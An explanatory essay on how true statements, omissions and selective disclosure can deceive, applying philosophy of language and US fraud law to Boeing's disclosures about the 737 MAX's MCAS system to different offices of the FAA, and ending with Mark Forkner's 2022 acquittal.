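# Half-truths, omissions and selective disclosure to different parts of a regulator

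## When does a true statement deceive?

A speaker can leave a listener with a false belief without saying anything false. He can state part of the truth, let an old statement stand after the facts have changed, or tell one person what he keeps from another. Philosophers of language study how this works, and courts have spent well over a century deciding when to hold the speaker liable, mostly in disputes over land, loans and company shares. The question gets harder when the listener is a regulator, because its offices do not all hear the same things. At the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, one group set the minimum pilot training for Boeing's 737 MAX while separate engineers judged whether the aircraft was airworthy, and Boeing dealt with both.

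### Five situations in one house sale

In the American case *Kraft v. Lowe*, the seller of a house said that the plumbing was all right. The plumbing did work, but the seller knew that the house wasn't connected to the public sewer. It drained into a septic tank, which the owner would eventually have to replace with a costly sewer connection.

Now suppose the buyer is a small housing charity, with a surveyor who inspects the house and a treasurer who sets the price. The same drains can lead to five different situations.

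- The seller lies if he says that the house is on the public sewer, knowing that it is not.
- He tells a half-truth if he says that the plumbing is all right and leaves out the septic tank. His statement is true as far as it goes, and it misleads because a qualifying fact is missing.
- He makes a pure omission if nobody raises the subject of drains and he does not raise it either. His silence does not make anything he has said misleading.
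- He lets a true statement become untrue if he says in March that the plumbing works, learns in April that a pipe has collapsed, and watches the charity sign in May. Lawyers say that he had a duty to correct the March statement.
- He discloses selectively if he tells the surveyor about the septic tank and keeps it from the treasurer, whose price depends on it.

Selective disclosure can overlap with the other categories. The seller may be lying to the treasurer, telling her a half-truth or merely keeping quiet, depending on what he has said to her. Whether the charity "knows" what only its surveyor knows is a separate and difficult question.

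Most philosophers define lying narrowly. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies when she tells someone something she believes is false, intending him to believe it. By this definition, omissions are not lies, and neither is a true statement that the speaker believes, even if she intends it to mislead. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. A minority of philosophers would call her answer a lie because of what it implies.

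Deception covers more than lying. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines it, roughly, as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, in a passage collected under *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, included deliberately withholding information from a person who then draws a false conclusion. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but deception in the first sense requires that someone end up with a false belief. PhilPapers' *Lying vs misleading* retells an old story in which Saint Athanasius was rowing on a river when his pursuers, not recognising him, asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he said, and rowed past. Moralists have credited him with not lying, but his answer left his pursuers no better informed than a lie would have.

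### How the listener fills the gap

Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language, gave the standard account of how a listener gets from true words to a further belief that the speaker never stated. He called the unstated part a conversational implicature. In the house sale, the treasurer asks about the plumbing and the seller says it is all right. She assumes that he knows the condition of his plumbing and that he is cooperating, which for Grice means (among other things) giving as much information as the exchange calls for and keeping to what is relevant. A cooperative seller who knew of a large bill to come would mention it in his answer. The seller mentions none, so she concludes that there is none.

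The buyer has reasoned sensibly at every step and ended up with a false belief. The seller can predict her reasoning, so he can mislead her by saying only the true sentence.

The inference fails if any of those assumptions fails. If the seller adds that he has only checked the pipes indoors, the treasurer can no longer conclude anything about what lies under the garden. Grice calls this cancelling the implicature. She also can't conclude much if she has reason to think the seller wouldn't know, or if both sides understand that he will volunteer nothing.

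Silence can also count as an answer in some settings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites *People v. Meza* (1987), in which a prospective juror in California stayed silent and did not raise his hand when the court questioned the panel. The court took this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. Judging whether someone deceived therefore requires looking at what had just been asked and how a listener there would understand the reply or the silence.

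### The third street

*Junius Construction Corp. v. Cohen*, the lawyers' stock example of a half-truth, concerned a land sale in Queens and reached New York's highest court, where Chief Judge Cardozo (1931) wrote the opinion. The contract of sale listed the burdens on the land, including two streets that appeared on the city's map but that the city had not yet opened. Opening them would take strips near the edges of the plot and leave it substantially intact. The seller left out another projected street on the same map, Rutledge Street, which would cut the plot roughly in half.

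The buyer wanted the land for a factory. It examined the records between signing and closing, refused to complete the purchase, and sued for its down payment and title expenses. The seller counterclaimed to force the sale through.

Cardozo declined to decide whether the seller had to mention projected streets. But he said that the seller, once he had started to list them, "could not fairly stop half way". Naming two streets was a "tacit representation" that there were no others, and certainly none that materially affected the value of the land. The buyer would infer, as Grice's account predicts, that whoever drew up the list had looked at the map and would not mention two minor risks but leave out a major one of the same kind. The partial list may even have done more harm than no list, since a buyer who had heard nothing about streets might well have checked the map before signing.

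The buyer won, although the seller argued that a line on a map does not stop anybody building until the city takes the land. Cardozo assumed this in the seller's favour but still found a misrepresentation, because the buyer had accepted two small risks and not the large one. The seller also argued that the city had since filed a new map without Rutledge Street. By then almost two years had passed since the closing date, and the buyer had offered evidence that the delay had defeated its plans and that its finances had changed.

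*Junius* carries over only partly to other settings. The buyer wanted to get out of a contract, and Cardozo held that for that purpose it made no difference whether the seller's silence was "innocent or deceitful". A plaintiff seeking damages for deceit must also prove something about the seller's state of mind. The case's account of what a partial list implies does carry over, and the US Supreme Court used it in *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016) when it applied the half-truth rule to claims for government payment.

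### The common-law rules

The American Law Institute, a private body, summarizes American judge-made law in its Restatements. Under section 529 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1977), a statement that is true as far as it goes is a fraudulent misrepresentation if the speaker knows or believes that it is materially misleading because he has failed to add a qualification. In *Tucker v. Beazley*, the defendant correctly gave the rental income of a rooming house as $297 but did not say that the rental had not received lawful approval. The court accepted that his statement was literally true but held that he had no right to leave out the rest.

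Under Section 551, a person who keeps quiet about a fact is liable as though he had denied it, but only if he had a duty to disclose it. Until a business deal closes, one party owes the other this duty in a handful of situations. *United States Nat. Bank of Oregon v. Fought* (Lent, 1981), an Oregon Supreme Court opinion, quotes three of them. A party must disclose what he knows to be necessary to keep a partial or ambiguous statement from misleading, and anything he later learns that makes his earlier statement untrue or misleading. He must also disclose facts basic to the transaction if he knows that the other side is about to go ahead under a mistake about them and would reasonably expect to be told.

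Half-truths therefore appear in both sections, and the Restatement's drafter noted the duplication. It reflects a disagreement about why half-truths are wrong. The Oregon court in *Gregory v. Novak* reasoned that a person who tells a half-truth takes on a duty to disclose the whole truth. Biggs (2011), writing about New Zealand contract law, rejects this. She argues that the speaker has only the ordinary duty not to mislead, and that the omission makes the original statement false.

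This distinction affects who can be liable. In *Fought*, a bank had lent a company more than $1.4 million and controlled the account into which all the company's receipts were supposed to go. The company's accountants prepared lists of cheques for the bank to approve every two weeks. They knew that the company's president was diverting receipts to his own account but did not tell the bank. Lent held that section 551 did not apply to the accountants because they were not parties to a transaction with the bank. An action for deceit does not require such a transaction, so that claim remained available. A company applying for a licence is not entering a transaction with the regulator in the ordinary sense either. Biggs's account fits licence applications better because it requires only a speaker and a misleading statement.

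The duty to correct is old, but its limits are unclear. In the British case *Brownlie v. Campbell* (1880), Lord Blackburn considered it fraud to make a statement in good faith, discover that it is untrue, and let the other side go on relying on it. Lent found two American cases on outdated statements contradictory, though their facts differ. In Maine, a retailer who had given a wholesaler a statement of his finances was liable for not reporting that they had changed, but he had agreed that the statement would count as renewed with each purchase. In Minnesota, a merchant was not liable when his report to a credit agency had become untrue by the time he bought goods 15 to 18 months later, and there was no evidence that he knew he was insolvent. A duty to correct is easiest to defend when the speaker knows both that the facts have changed and that the listener is still relying on the old statement.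 In a sale, correction comes too late to matter after the closing date, but an operating licence usually has no such cutoff.

The Restatement is not binding by itself. Justice Linde, concurring in *Fought*, complained that the parties had treated it like a statute. According to JD Supra, the Texas Supreme Court has neither adopted nor rejected section 551.

### Where silence stops being a pure omission

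The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. et al. v. Moab Partners, L. P., et al* (2024), distinguished half-truths from pure omissions in securities fraud. Macquarie owned terminals that stored a fuel oil with a sulphur content near 3%. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping body capped the sulphur content of ships' fuel at 0.5%, to apply by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. Its shares fell about 41% when it announced in 2018 that customers were contracting for less storage, and an investor sued.

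The anti-fraud rule covers only omissions that make "statements made" misleading. In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission if he says nothing to his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert. A separate regulation requires companies to report known trends that are likely to affect their revenue, and the investor argued that readers who know about that regulation will take silence to mean that no such trend exists. This argument from implicature has some merit, but the Court unanimously rejected it, partly because it would turn every omission of a required fact into a half-truth.

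The Court expressly declined to explain when a statement is misleading as a half-truth, and most of the difficulty lies there. The appeals court had said that a company which speaks on a topic must tell the whole truth about it, but applying that formula depends on how broadly the topic is defined. The list in *Junius* was missing a street if its topic was projected streets, but complete if its topic was streets near the boundary. Cardozo called the bisecting street a risk "like in kind but vastly greater in degree", which suggests looking at what the listener was using the list for, but doesn't give a rule that anyone could apply mechanically to a thousand-page submission.

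### What else a plaintiff has to prove

Winning a fraud case usually takes more than showing that a statement misled somebody. Materiality requires that the misstated or omitted fact could have affected the recipient's decision. The Massachusetts jury instruction *Misrepresentation* (2021) defines a material fact as one that was important to the plaintiff's decision, and other laws use other tests. Rutledge Street was material because it would have split the factory site.

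Scienter is the state of mind that the law requires. Lent held that a plaintiff claiming deceit in Oregon can establish scienter by showing that the defendant meant to mislead, knew he was misleading, or recklessly disregarded whether he was. The plaintiff need not prove a wish to defraud. The ALI Adviser reported in 2023 that the Supreme Court had used these common-law standards to interpret the False Claims Act, which imposes civil liability for knowingly submitting false claims for government money.

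Reliance means the recipient acted on the statement and had good enough reason to. A careless recipient can still recover under the Restatement if his reliance was justified. A recipient who already knew the truth did not rely on the falsehood. This rule is simple to apply to one person but much harder to apply to an agency with several offices.

A speaker can mislead someone without addressing him directly. *Section 8.5 Generally* (2016), part of a tort law handbook, describes the Missouri rule that a misrepresentation counts if the speaker intended or expected someone to pass its substance on to the plaintiff and so influence him. A half-truth told to one office of a regulator can reach another in this way.

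When a company gives a regulator a true but incomplete account, then, the dispute is usually over some of these questions:

- What did the company say, and in answer to what?
- What would the recipient reasonably take that to imply?
- What did the company leave out?
- Could the missing fact have changed the decision?
- Who knew it, inside the company and inside the agency?
- Which office did the company tell, and which office had to decide?

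## What did Boeing tell each part of the FAA?

Boeing has admitted most of the facts needed to answer those questions for the 737 MAX. In January 2021 it signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a criminal charge but hold off pursuing it as long as the company meets their terms. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Information* (2021) charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States by dishonestly interfering with the work of the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG). Boeing accepted the 54-paragraph statement of facts attached to the department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) as "true and accurate" and promised not to dispute it if the prosecution went ahead.

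These admissions bind only Boeing. They concern two of its pilots, whom the statement of facts does not name. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, attributes one of the key emails to Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot. Forkner admitted nothing, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

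### Two decisions and two sets of staff

Before a US airline could fly a new aircraft, the FAA had to decide whether it met airworthiness standards and how much training its pilots would need. Certification engineers worked on airworthiness and the AEG set the training. According to the Department of Justice, these were "entirely different groups" with their own staff, structures and reporting lines. Boeing divided its work the same way. The two pilots belonged to its Flight Technical Team, which dealt with the AEG, and a separate group gave the FAA the information it needed to judge airworthiness.

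The AEG compared the MAX with the previous version of the aircraft, the 737 NG, and set a minimum level of "differences training" for pilots moving from one to the other. It published its decision in a Flight Standardization Board report (the training report), which also contained information about aircraft systems that Boeing had to put into the manuals and training materials for US airlines. If the AEG left a system out of the report, pilots might never read about it.

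Differences training runs from Level A, the lightest, to Level E. Level B generally meant a computer course that a pilot could finish in hours on a tablet anywhere. Level D generally meant a session in a full-flight simulator, which cost millions of dollars. The pilot had to travel to the simulator, and the airline lost the revenue from the flights he would otherwise have flown. An airline that already flew the 737 NG therefore had a good reason to buy the MAX instead of the aircraft from Boeing's rival if its pilots needed only Level B training.

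Boeing made keeping pilot training within Level B one of its stated design objectives. In May 2013 the MAX's chief project engineer listed the risks to the programme, and the House committee found that one was that adding MCAS could push training past 16 hours of Level B. The technical pilots also felt pressure to protect Level B. One wrote to the other in 2014 that "nothing can jepordize level b", and the chief technical pilot joked in an email that if Boeing lost Level B, he would be the man who cost it tens of millions of dollars.

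He may have guessed low, since the Department of Justice based Boeing's fine on a gain of $243.6 million, the amount Boeing had saved, by its own cost estimate, by avoiding simulator training. Boeing admitted that the AEG had relied partly on outdated information about MCAS, and that the missing information was relevant to what the AEG put in its report. That is probably enough for materiality, even though Boeing did not admit that the AEG would have required simulator training if it had known everything.

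### A system that changed after the briefing

The MAX had larger engines than the 737 NG. Their size and position tended to make the nose pitch up in a high-speed wind-up turn, a sharp corkscrew manoeuvre that regulators use as a test and that passengers should never experience. Boeing risked failing the airworthiness standards unless it fixed this, so it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer at the tail. In the original design, MCAS could activate only in that kind of turn, at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8 (60% to 80% of the speed of sound).

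The FAA's certification engineers had to judge whether MCAS was safe and solved the handling problem, and the AEG had to judge whether it gave pilots anything new to learn.

Boeing employees had discussed how to present MCAS as early as 2013. According to the House committee, the minutes of one meeting included a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". The employees agreed to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system that also moved the stabilizer. They put the plan to a colleague whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf, and the colleague agreed.

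The committee accepted that this description was technically correct. It may still have been a half-truth, because a reader told that something has been added to a familiar system will expect the result to behave in a familiar way. Indonesian investigators later pointed out that MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than speed trim did. Boeing told the committee that its employees had disclosed MCAS by name many times and had expressly called it "new", and the committee conceded that some of Boeing's communications with the FAA did call it new. Whether the speed-trim description misled a particular official therefore depends on what else that official had read. The 2013 plan does not appear in the statement of facts, and Boeing has not admitted deceiving anyone.

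In early 2016 Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly at lower speeds when it was close to stalling. Boeing widened the range of speeds at which MCAS could activate to about Mach 0.2 to 0.8, when the aircraft registered a high angle of attack (a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The new range covered nearly all the speeds at which the MAX flew, including those around takeoff and landing, so a system built for a test manoeuvre could now activate near the ground with passengers on board. Boeing also raised the maximum stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

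### What the AEG heard

In June 2015, before the redesign, the chief technical pilot and other Boeing employees briefed the AEG. They said MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, and afterwards they repeated this to an AEG employee.

Boeing's programme leaders approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, the House committee found, Forkner emailed an AEG official asking to remove MCAS from the flight crew's operating manual and training material. He wrote that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", meaning the range of conditions in which the aircraft ordinarily flies. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign. The two executives who had approved it thought somebody should have told him, but neither was certain anybody had.

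Boeing admitted in 2021 that it had told only the FAA personnel responsible for airworthiness that it had expanded MCAS, and not the AEG personnel who were writing the training report.

On 16 August 2016 the AEG provisionally chose Level B, partly because it believed MCAS was still limited to wind-up turns. The chief technical pilot told colleagues that the programme's managers were "VERY happy", and acknowledged in the same email that the approval assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane". In November he opposed reporting a possible change to a different part of the flight controls. He wrote that Boeing had persuaded the regulators that there were no differences, and that telling them otherwise would be "a huge threat" to Level B.

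Five days after writing that, on 15 November 2016, he was flying the MAX in a simulator when he noticed MCAS activating at low speed. He messaged his colleague on the team, "Oh shocker alerT!", and reported that MCAS was now active down to Mach 0.2. He added, "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." His colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because no one had told the two of them.

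The AEG employee who had heard the 2015 description asked the chief technical pilot about the simulator flight soon afterwards. Boeing admitted that the pilot intentionally withheld the change. Around the same time, a senior Boeing engineer confirmed to the pilot that MCAS could activate outside wind-up turns and suggested experts who could tell him more.

The AEG sent Boeing a draft of the training report on 17 November. Boeing returned it on 22 November with a proposal from its chief technical pilot to delete a reference to MCAS. "We agreed not to reference MCAS since it's outside normal operating envelope," he explained. He gave the same reason when he wrote to the AEG again on 17 January 2017, asking it to delete MCAS and to "recall we decided we weren't going to cover it". The AEG removed everything about MCAS.

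The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group published its report on 737 MAX pilot training on 5 July 2017. The report required Level B training and did not mention MCAS. Boeing sent it to airlines two days later. For more than a year, pilots flew the MAX with manuals and training materials that also left out MCAS.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The AEG learned only after the crash that Boeing had expanded MCAS. The colleague from the 2016 chat had by then succeeded Forkner as chief technical pilot, and he told an AEG employee that he had not known of the expansion either. He also caused Boeing to tell the AEG, in a presentation about Boeing's internal investigation, that the two sides had "discussed and agreed on" removing MCAS from the report. In March 2019 a second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157 people. The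 FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

### Classifying the conduct

| Date | What Boeing told the AEG, or failed to tell it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | MCAS can activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn | Accurate when made |
| 30 March 2016 | MCAS works only far outside normal flight, so the crew manual can omit it | Possibly out of date by a few hours, with no proof that Forkner knew |
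| August 2016 | Nothing about the redesign, while the AEG provisionally chooses Level B | Failure to correct by the company, though its two pilots apparently did not know yet |
| November 2016 | The chief technical pilot leaves out the change when asked about his simulator flight | Failure to correct, and probably a half-truth |
| November 2016 and January 2017 | The AEG should delete MCAS, as agreed, because it is outside normal flight | Half-truth |
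| After the Lion Air crash | The new chief technical pilot had not known of the expansion | Lie |
| After the Lion Air crash | Boeing and the AEG had agreed to remove MCAS | Half-truth |

All of this was part of a larger selective disclosure. But a company can send information to the wrong office simply because it is disorganised, so how each act should be classified depends on what the person speaking to the AEG knew at the time.

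The colleague in the chat was right that the 2015 briefing was not a lie, because what the chief technical pilot said was true at the time and he believed it. The problem began after the two men talked. They then knew that the old description was wrong and that the AEG was still relying on it, which is when the duty to correct is strongest. Boeing admitted that both men understood they were responsible for updating the AEG about relevant changes to the flight controls. The charge fits this reading because it dates the conspiracy from November 2016, not from the redesign in March.

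The conversation about the simulator flight is harder to classify because Boeing's admissions do not include the pilot's exact words. If he described the flight but left out the most surprising thing that happened on it, he told a half-truth. If he declined to discuss the flight, he only failed to correct the earlier briefing.

The deletion requests leave much less room for argument than Boeing's silence, because in them Boeing asked the AEG to act and gave a reason. As Boeing said, the AEG had agreed earlier to leave MCAS out. Boeing's other claim, that MCAS operated outside the normal envelope, was at least arguable even after the redesign, since a passenger jet does not normally fly at a high angle of attack. The Department of Justice did not need to settle that point, because Boeing admitted that the requests deceived the AEG into believing that the basis for the earlier agreement "remained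 the same".

An AEG employee reading the January email would naturally have understood it that way. Reminding a colleague of a joint decision and the reason for it implies that the reason still holds. The words "recall we decided" also encourage the reader to treat the matter as closed, although the redesign was a good reason to reopen it. The seller in *Junius* left a street off his list, whereas Boeing gave the AEG the old reason for a decision and left out what had since happened to that reason.

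The other elements of deception are also easier to show here than for the earlier silence. The AEG was deciding whether to describe MCAS, so the missing fact bore directly on its decision, and it did what Boeing asked. The evidence of scienter includes a chat in which the chief technical pilot discussed the expansion only a week before the first request. Boeing admitted that, after the chat, the senior engineer confirmed the change to him, and that both pilots kept quiet to avoid endangering the training decision. The chat alone would leave some doubt, because he attributed the explanation to a simulator engineer who "thinks" this was happening, and he might have suspected a fault in the simulator. The second request came two months after the chat, which makes an oversight less likely.

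The presentation after the Lion Air crash repeated the same half-truth. Boeing and the AEG had agreed to remove MCAS, but Boeing left out that the AEG had done so under a false impression. The people who gave the presentation may not have known this. Boeing admitted that the new chief technical pilot had not disclosed the "shocker alert" chat, and so the company ended up misleading the AEG about its own investigation.

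The statement of facts contains no clear example of a pure omission, because Boeing had already told the AEG something about MCAS and its later silences left that description uncorrected. The House committee found a better candidate in a 2012 simulator test, in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited the finding in internal documents for years but never gave it to the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to. Withholding the finding was a pure omission if Boeing had told the FAA nothing about how quickly pilots would react, but if Boeing had submitted a safety assessment that assumed a quick reaction, leaving out the test could have made that assessment a half-truth.

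### What the airworthiness staff understood

In 2021 the Department of Justice gave Boeing some credit for telling the airworthiness personnel about the expansion. This was one of its reasons for not appointing an independent monitor. It had also concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. These were the prosecutors' judgments and not part of the facts that Boeing admitted. A few months earlier, the House committee had taken a harsher view, tracing a company-wide effort to play down MCAS to the 2013 meeting. But it was more cautious about intent, finding it "difficult to know" whether Boeing had removed MCAS from the manuals to deceive or through poor judgment. The committee had not been able to interview Forkner, and its report did not discuss the "shocker alert" chat in its account of the removal.

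The official reviews cast doubt on how much the airworthiness staff had learned from what Boeing told them. The FAA commissioned one review, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, from a panel of its own experts and others from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that Boeing had not updated some of its certification documents as MCAS changed, and that the documents did not present MCAS as one complete function. The panel found the material so extensive and fragmented that it was difficult to assess whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance.

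The panel wrote, in a passage the House committee quoted, that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS", but that Boeing's information had reached "disconnected groups" in pieces, making it hard for anyone to see its full implications. The panel believed that FAA technical staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded an issue paper, a document the FAA uses to work through a difficult certification question. It thought such a paper would have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose. None of the 88 issue papers the FAA produced on the MAX was specifically about MCAS.

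The FAA had also handed much of the checking to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. Two safety analyses covered MCAS, and the FAA had originally planned to approve both itself. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it returned the other for corrections and delegated that approval too. In these same weeks, Boeing was asking the AEG to delete MCAS from the training report.

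Some of the blame for poor communication therefore belongs to the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the pilots who test an aircraft for certification may know little about airline operations, while those who evaluate its operation may know little about certification. It recommended bringing the two functions together. But the panel also attributed the AEG's ignorance partly to the removal of MCAS from the draft crew manual, which left the training board "not fully aware" of the system and unable to assess what pilots needed to learn. Boeing had asked for that removal, so it contributed to the communication failure inside the FAA. If the draft manual had described the new MCAS, the AEG could have learned about it there, even though the certification side had not passed on the information.

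The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), its internal watchdog, reached similar conclusions. In March 2019, the Secretary of Transportation asked the OIG for a detailed factual history of how the FAA certified the MAX. According to that history, which the House committee quoted, Boeing gave the FAA limited information in its early briefings and presented MCAS as a modification of speed trim that would activate only under certain conditions, so FAA engineers did not examine it closely. A second OIG report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, described a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. It found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though both organisations had followed the established certification process.

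The FAA's own staff took a similar view of the process. In a draft review after the Lion Air crash, they found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no "noncompliances" (breaches of the certification rules). The House committee blamed the rules for this, and Congress tightened them in a 2020 law.

Boeing's admissions do not make it entirely clear which airworthiness personnel it had told. Courthouse News reported the Inspector General's finding that FAA employees involved in flight tests knew about the changes to MCAS, while certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training said they did not. Several certification engineers told investigators that they first got a full picture of the system in a review that began in January 2019, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. They gave these accounts after two crashes, when they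 had reason to emphasise what Boeing had kept from them. Boeing told the House committee that it had shared the wider speed range with the FAA "on numerous occasions", and that FAA personnel had watched the expanded MCAS work during certification flights.

These accounts are compatible if Boeing's disclosure reached mainly the flight-test staff. Those staff worked on airworthiness, which fits Boeing's admissions, and they would have seen MCAS activate at low speed. But they did not review its safety analysis or decide how much training pilots needed.

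## If one office knew, was the regulator deceived?

If the flight-test staff knew about the expanded MCAS but the AEG did not, whether Boeing deceived the regulator depends on who counts as the regulator.

On the single-body view, telling the agency's engineers counts as telling the whole agency. On the deciding-office view, a company deceives the agency if it deceives the people making the decision, whatever their colleagues know.

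### The agency as a single body

Boeing needed the FAA's approval, and the FAA chose how to divide up the work. In the house sale, the charity likewise sent its own surveyor to look at the drains. A seller who tells the surveyor about the septic tank can reasonably expect him to mention it to the treasurer, and if he forgets, the charity's complaint is with him.

Judging deception office by office would make companies responsible for passing information between offices of the same agency. It could also reward an agency for poor internal communication, since the less its offices share with each other, the more often one of them can claim that a company misled it.

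A company can also fairly ask why one official's knowledge shouldn't count as the government's, if one employee's knowledge is enough to make a company liable. In *Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River Co.* (2003), a company had certified that a subcontract involved no conflict of interest. According to Crowell & Moring's *Fourth Circuit Interprets Corporate Knowledge And Materiality Under FCA*, the appeals court held that the company acted knowingly because one employee knew the facts that made the certificate false, even though nobody had shown that this employee knew the certificate existed.

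Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, talked about the FAA in this way before the Senate in October 2019. He said that Boeing had shared MCAS's reliance on a single sensor "with the FAA", and that the design description covered MCAS's ability to activate more than once in a flight (Office of Senator Cantwell, 2019). Senator Cantwell asked him what Forkner had meant by unknowingly lying to the FAA. Muilenburg wasn't sure, and she replied that in that case he also didn't know what Boeing had failed to disclose.

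Jacobsen (2024), an FAA engineer, gave the Senate a different account. He testified that he was shocked to learn that the FAA had certified such a critical function with only one sensor input. He thought at least half a dozen experienced engineers in the FAA's Seattle office would have rejected the original design immediately if they had known about it. He and Muilenburg could both be right, because the people Boeing told may not have included Jacobsen or the colleagues he had in mind. His testimony is less useful as evidence of Boeing's motives, because he took his explanation from the 2013 meeting minutes in the House committee's report.

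Their disagreement shows a practical weakness in the single-body view. "We told the FAA" can be true if Boeing told anyone there, even someone who couldn't act on the information.

### The office that decides

Deception requires someone to hold a false belief. The AEG set the training level based on what its own staff believed about MCAS, and they remained mistaken even though an engineer elsewhere in the FAA knew better.

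A company also usually knows which office is deciding. Boeing had assigned a team to deal with the AEG. Courthouse News reported that Stacey Klein, who led the FAA's work on pilot training for the MAX, testified that she and Forkner were direct counterparts and that she relied on him to tell her about design changes. Because Boeing had set up that channel, it could not easily claim that it expected her to learn about a design change some other way.

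The prosecutors took the deciding-office view. They charged Boeing with defrauding the AEG. They gave the company some credit for having told the airworthiness officials, but did not treat that as a defence.

This view also answers the argument from symmetry. One good reason to count an employee's knowledge as the company's is that the company could otherwise escape liability by keeping its staff from sharing what they know. Counting every official's knowledge as the agency's would make it easier to escape liability. A company could tell the truth to an office that had no use for it, mislead the office that needed it, and then cite what it told the first office in its defence.

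The single-body view is most persuasive when the company has only kept quiet. If Boeing had never said anything to the AEG about MCAS, it could have argued that it had told the FAA and assumed the information would be shared internally. The view is much less persuasive once the company makes a misleading statement to the deciding office, as Boeing admitted doing when it asked the AEG to delete MCAS from the training report. The AEG acted on the reason Boeing gave it, and telling the engineers more did not make that reason less misleading.

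The deciding-office view is harder to defend when the deciding official had a chance to learn the truth and didn't take it. Forkner's lawyers said this had happened.

### The trial of Mark Forkner

A federal grand jury indicted Forkner on six counts in 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. Two of those counts alleged fraud involving aircraft parts. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed both before trial because MCAS is software and did not meet the statute's definition of a "part".

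In the other four counts, which were for wire fraud, prosecutors alleged that Forkner deceived the AEG, which therefore left MCAS out of its report. They said he then sent the report to airlines without telling them what he had withheld, so the airlines paid Boeing tens of millions of dollars for aircraft while lacking important information. To convict him on these counts, the jury had to connect what he told a regulator with a scheme to get money from Boeing's customers.

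Klein was the prosecution's main witness on the first step. She told the jury that Forkner had lied to her by saying MCAS would never activate in normal airline use. She also described him as a bully who turned red, raised his voice and slammed his hands on the table. Prosecutors showed the jury the "shocker alert" chat. Forkner's lawyers later listed two pieces of government evidence that he knew about the change, the chat and a phone call.

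On materiality, the prosecutors asked Klein what difference it would have made to know that MCAS operated down to Mach 0.2. She said it would have affected the Level B decision, because her group would have had to redo its evaluation of the pilots' training manoeuvres. The result, she said, would have been training in a full-flight simulator. In their closing argument, the prosecutors reminded the jury that the information only had to be capable of influencing her decision, and said her testimony went further than that.

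The defence said that Boeing's engineers had never told Forkner about the expansion, so he had told Klein what he knew. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Fort Worth jury finds former Boeing test pilot not guilty*, his lawyers said the chat was a complaint about a flight simulator and called him a scapegoat for Boeing and FAA officials who wanted to avoid blame. Boeing had admitted that a senior engineer confirmed the change to Forkner, but that admission did not bind him.

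His lawyers' second argument was "FAA knew & it was immaterial", as they summarised it in a slide presentation for a legal conference (Gerger Hennessy Martin, *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial*, 2022). This is the single-body view used as a criminal defence. It would help Forkner even if he had known everything, and he needed only one of the two arguments to leave the jury in reasonable doubt.

Some people inside the FAA also thought the department was prosecuting the wrong man. *FAA Officials Channel Perry Mason* (Negroni, 2022) described a slide presentation that four unnamed officials had given to the prosecutors. The officials called the case a "potential miscarriage of justice" and blamed the crashes on engineering, arguing that a fault in one sensor should never have been able to set off MCAS. They may well have been right about the engineering, but that does not settle whether Forkner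 misled Klein about when MCAS operated.

Testimony took less than three days. Forkner did not testify, and the only defence witness was a current Boeing pilot who spoke for about an hour. On 23 March 2022 the jury deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted him on all four remaining counts.

The jurors returned a general verdict of not guilty on each count, without giving reasons. They may have believed that Forkner never understood MCAS had changed, or they may have doubted Klein's account of what he told her. They may have thought that the FAA already knew, or that Forkner misled Klein but had no scheme to take the airlines' money. Individual jurors could also have had different reasons for the same verdict.

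AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case* said that the jury had "apparently accepted" the defence that the engineers hadn't told the pilot. That is a reasonable guess, since this was his lawyers' main argument, but the verdict doesn't confirm it. The short deliberation suggests that the jurors found the prosecution's case weak, but it doesn't show which part they rejected. The acquittal is therefore not a finding that the FAA knew about the change, or that telling one office is enough.

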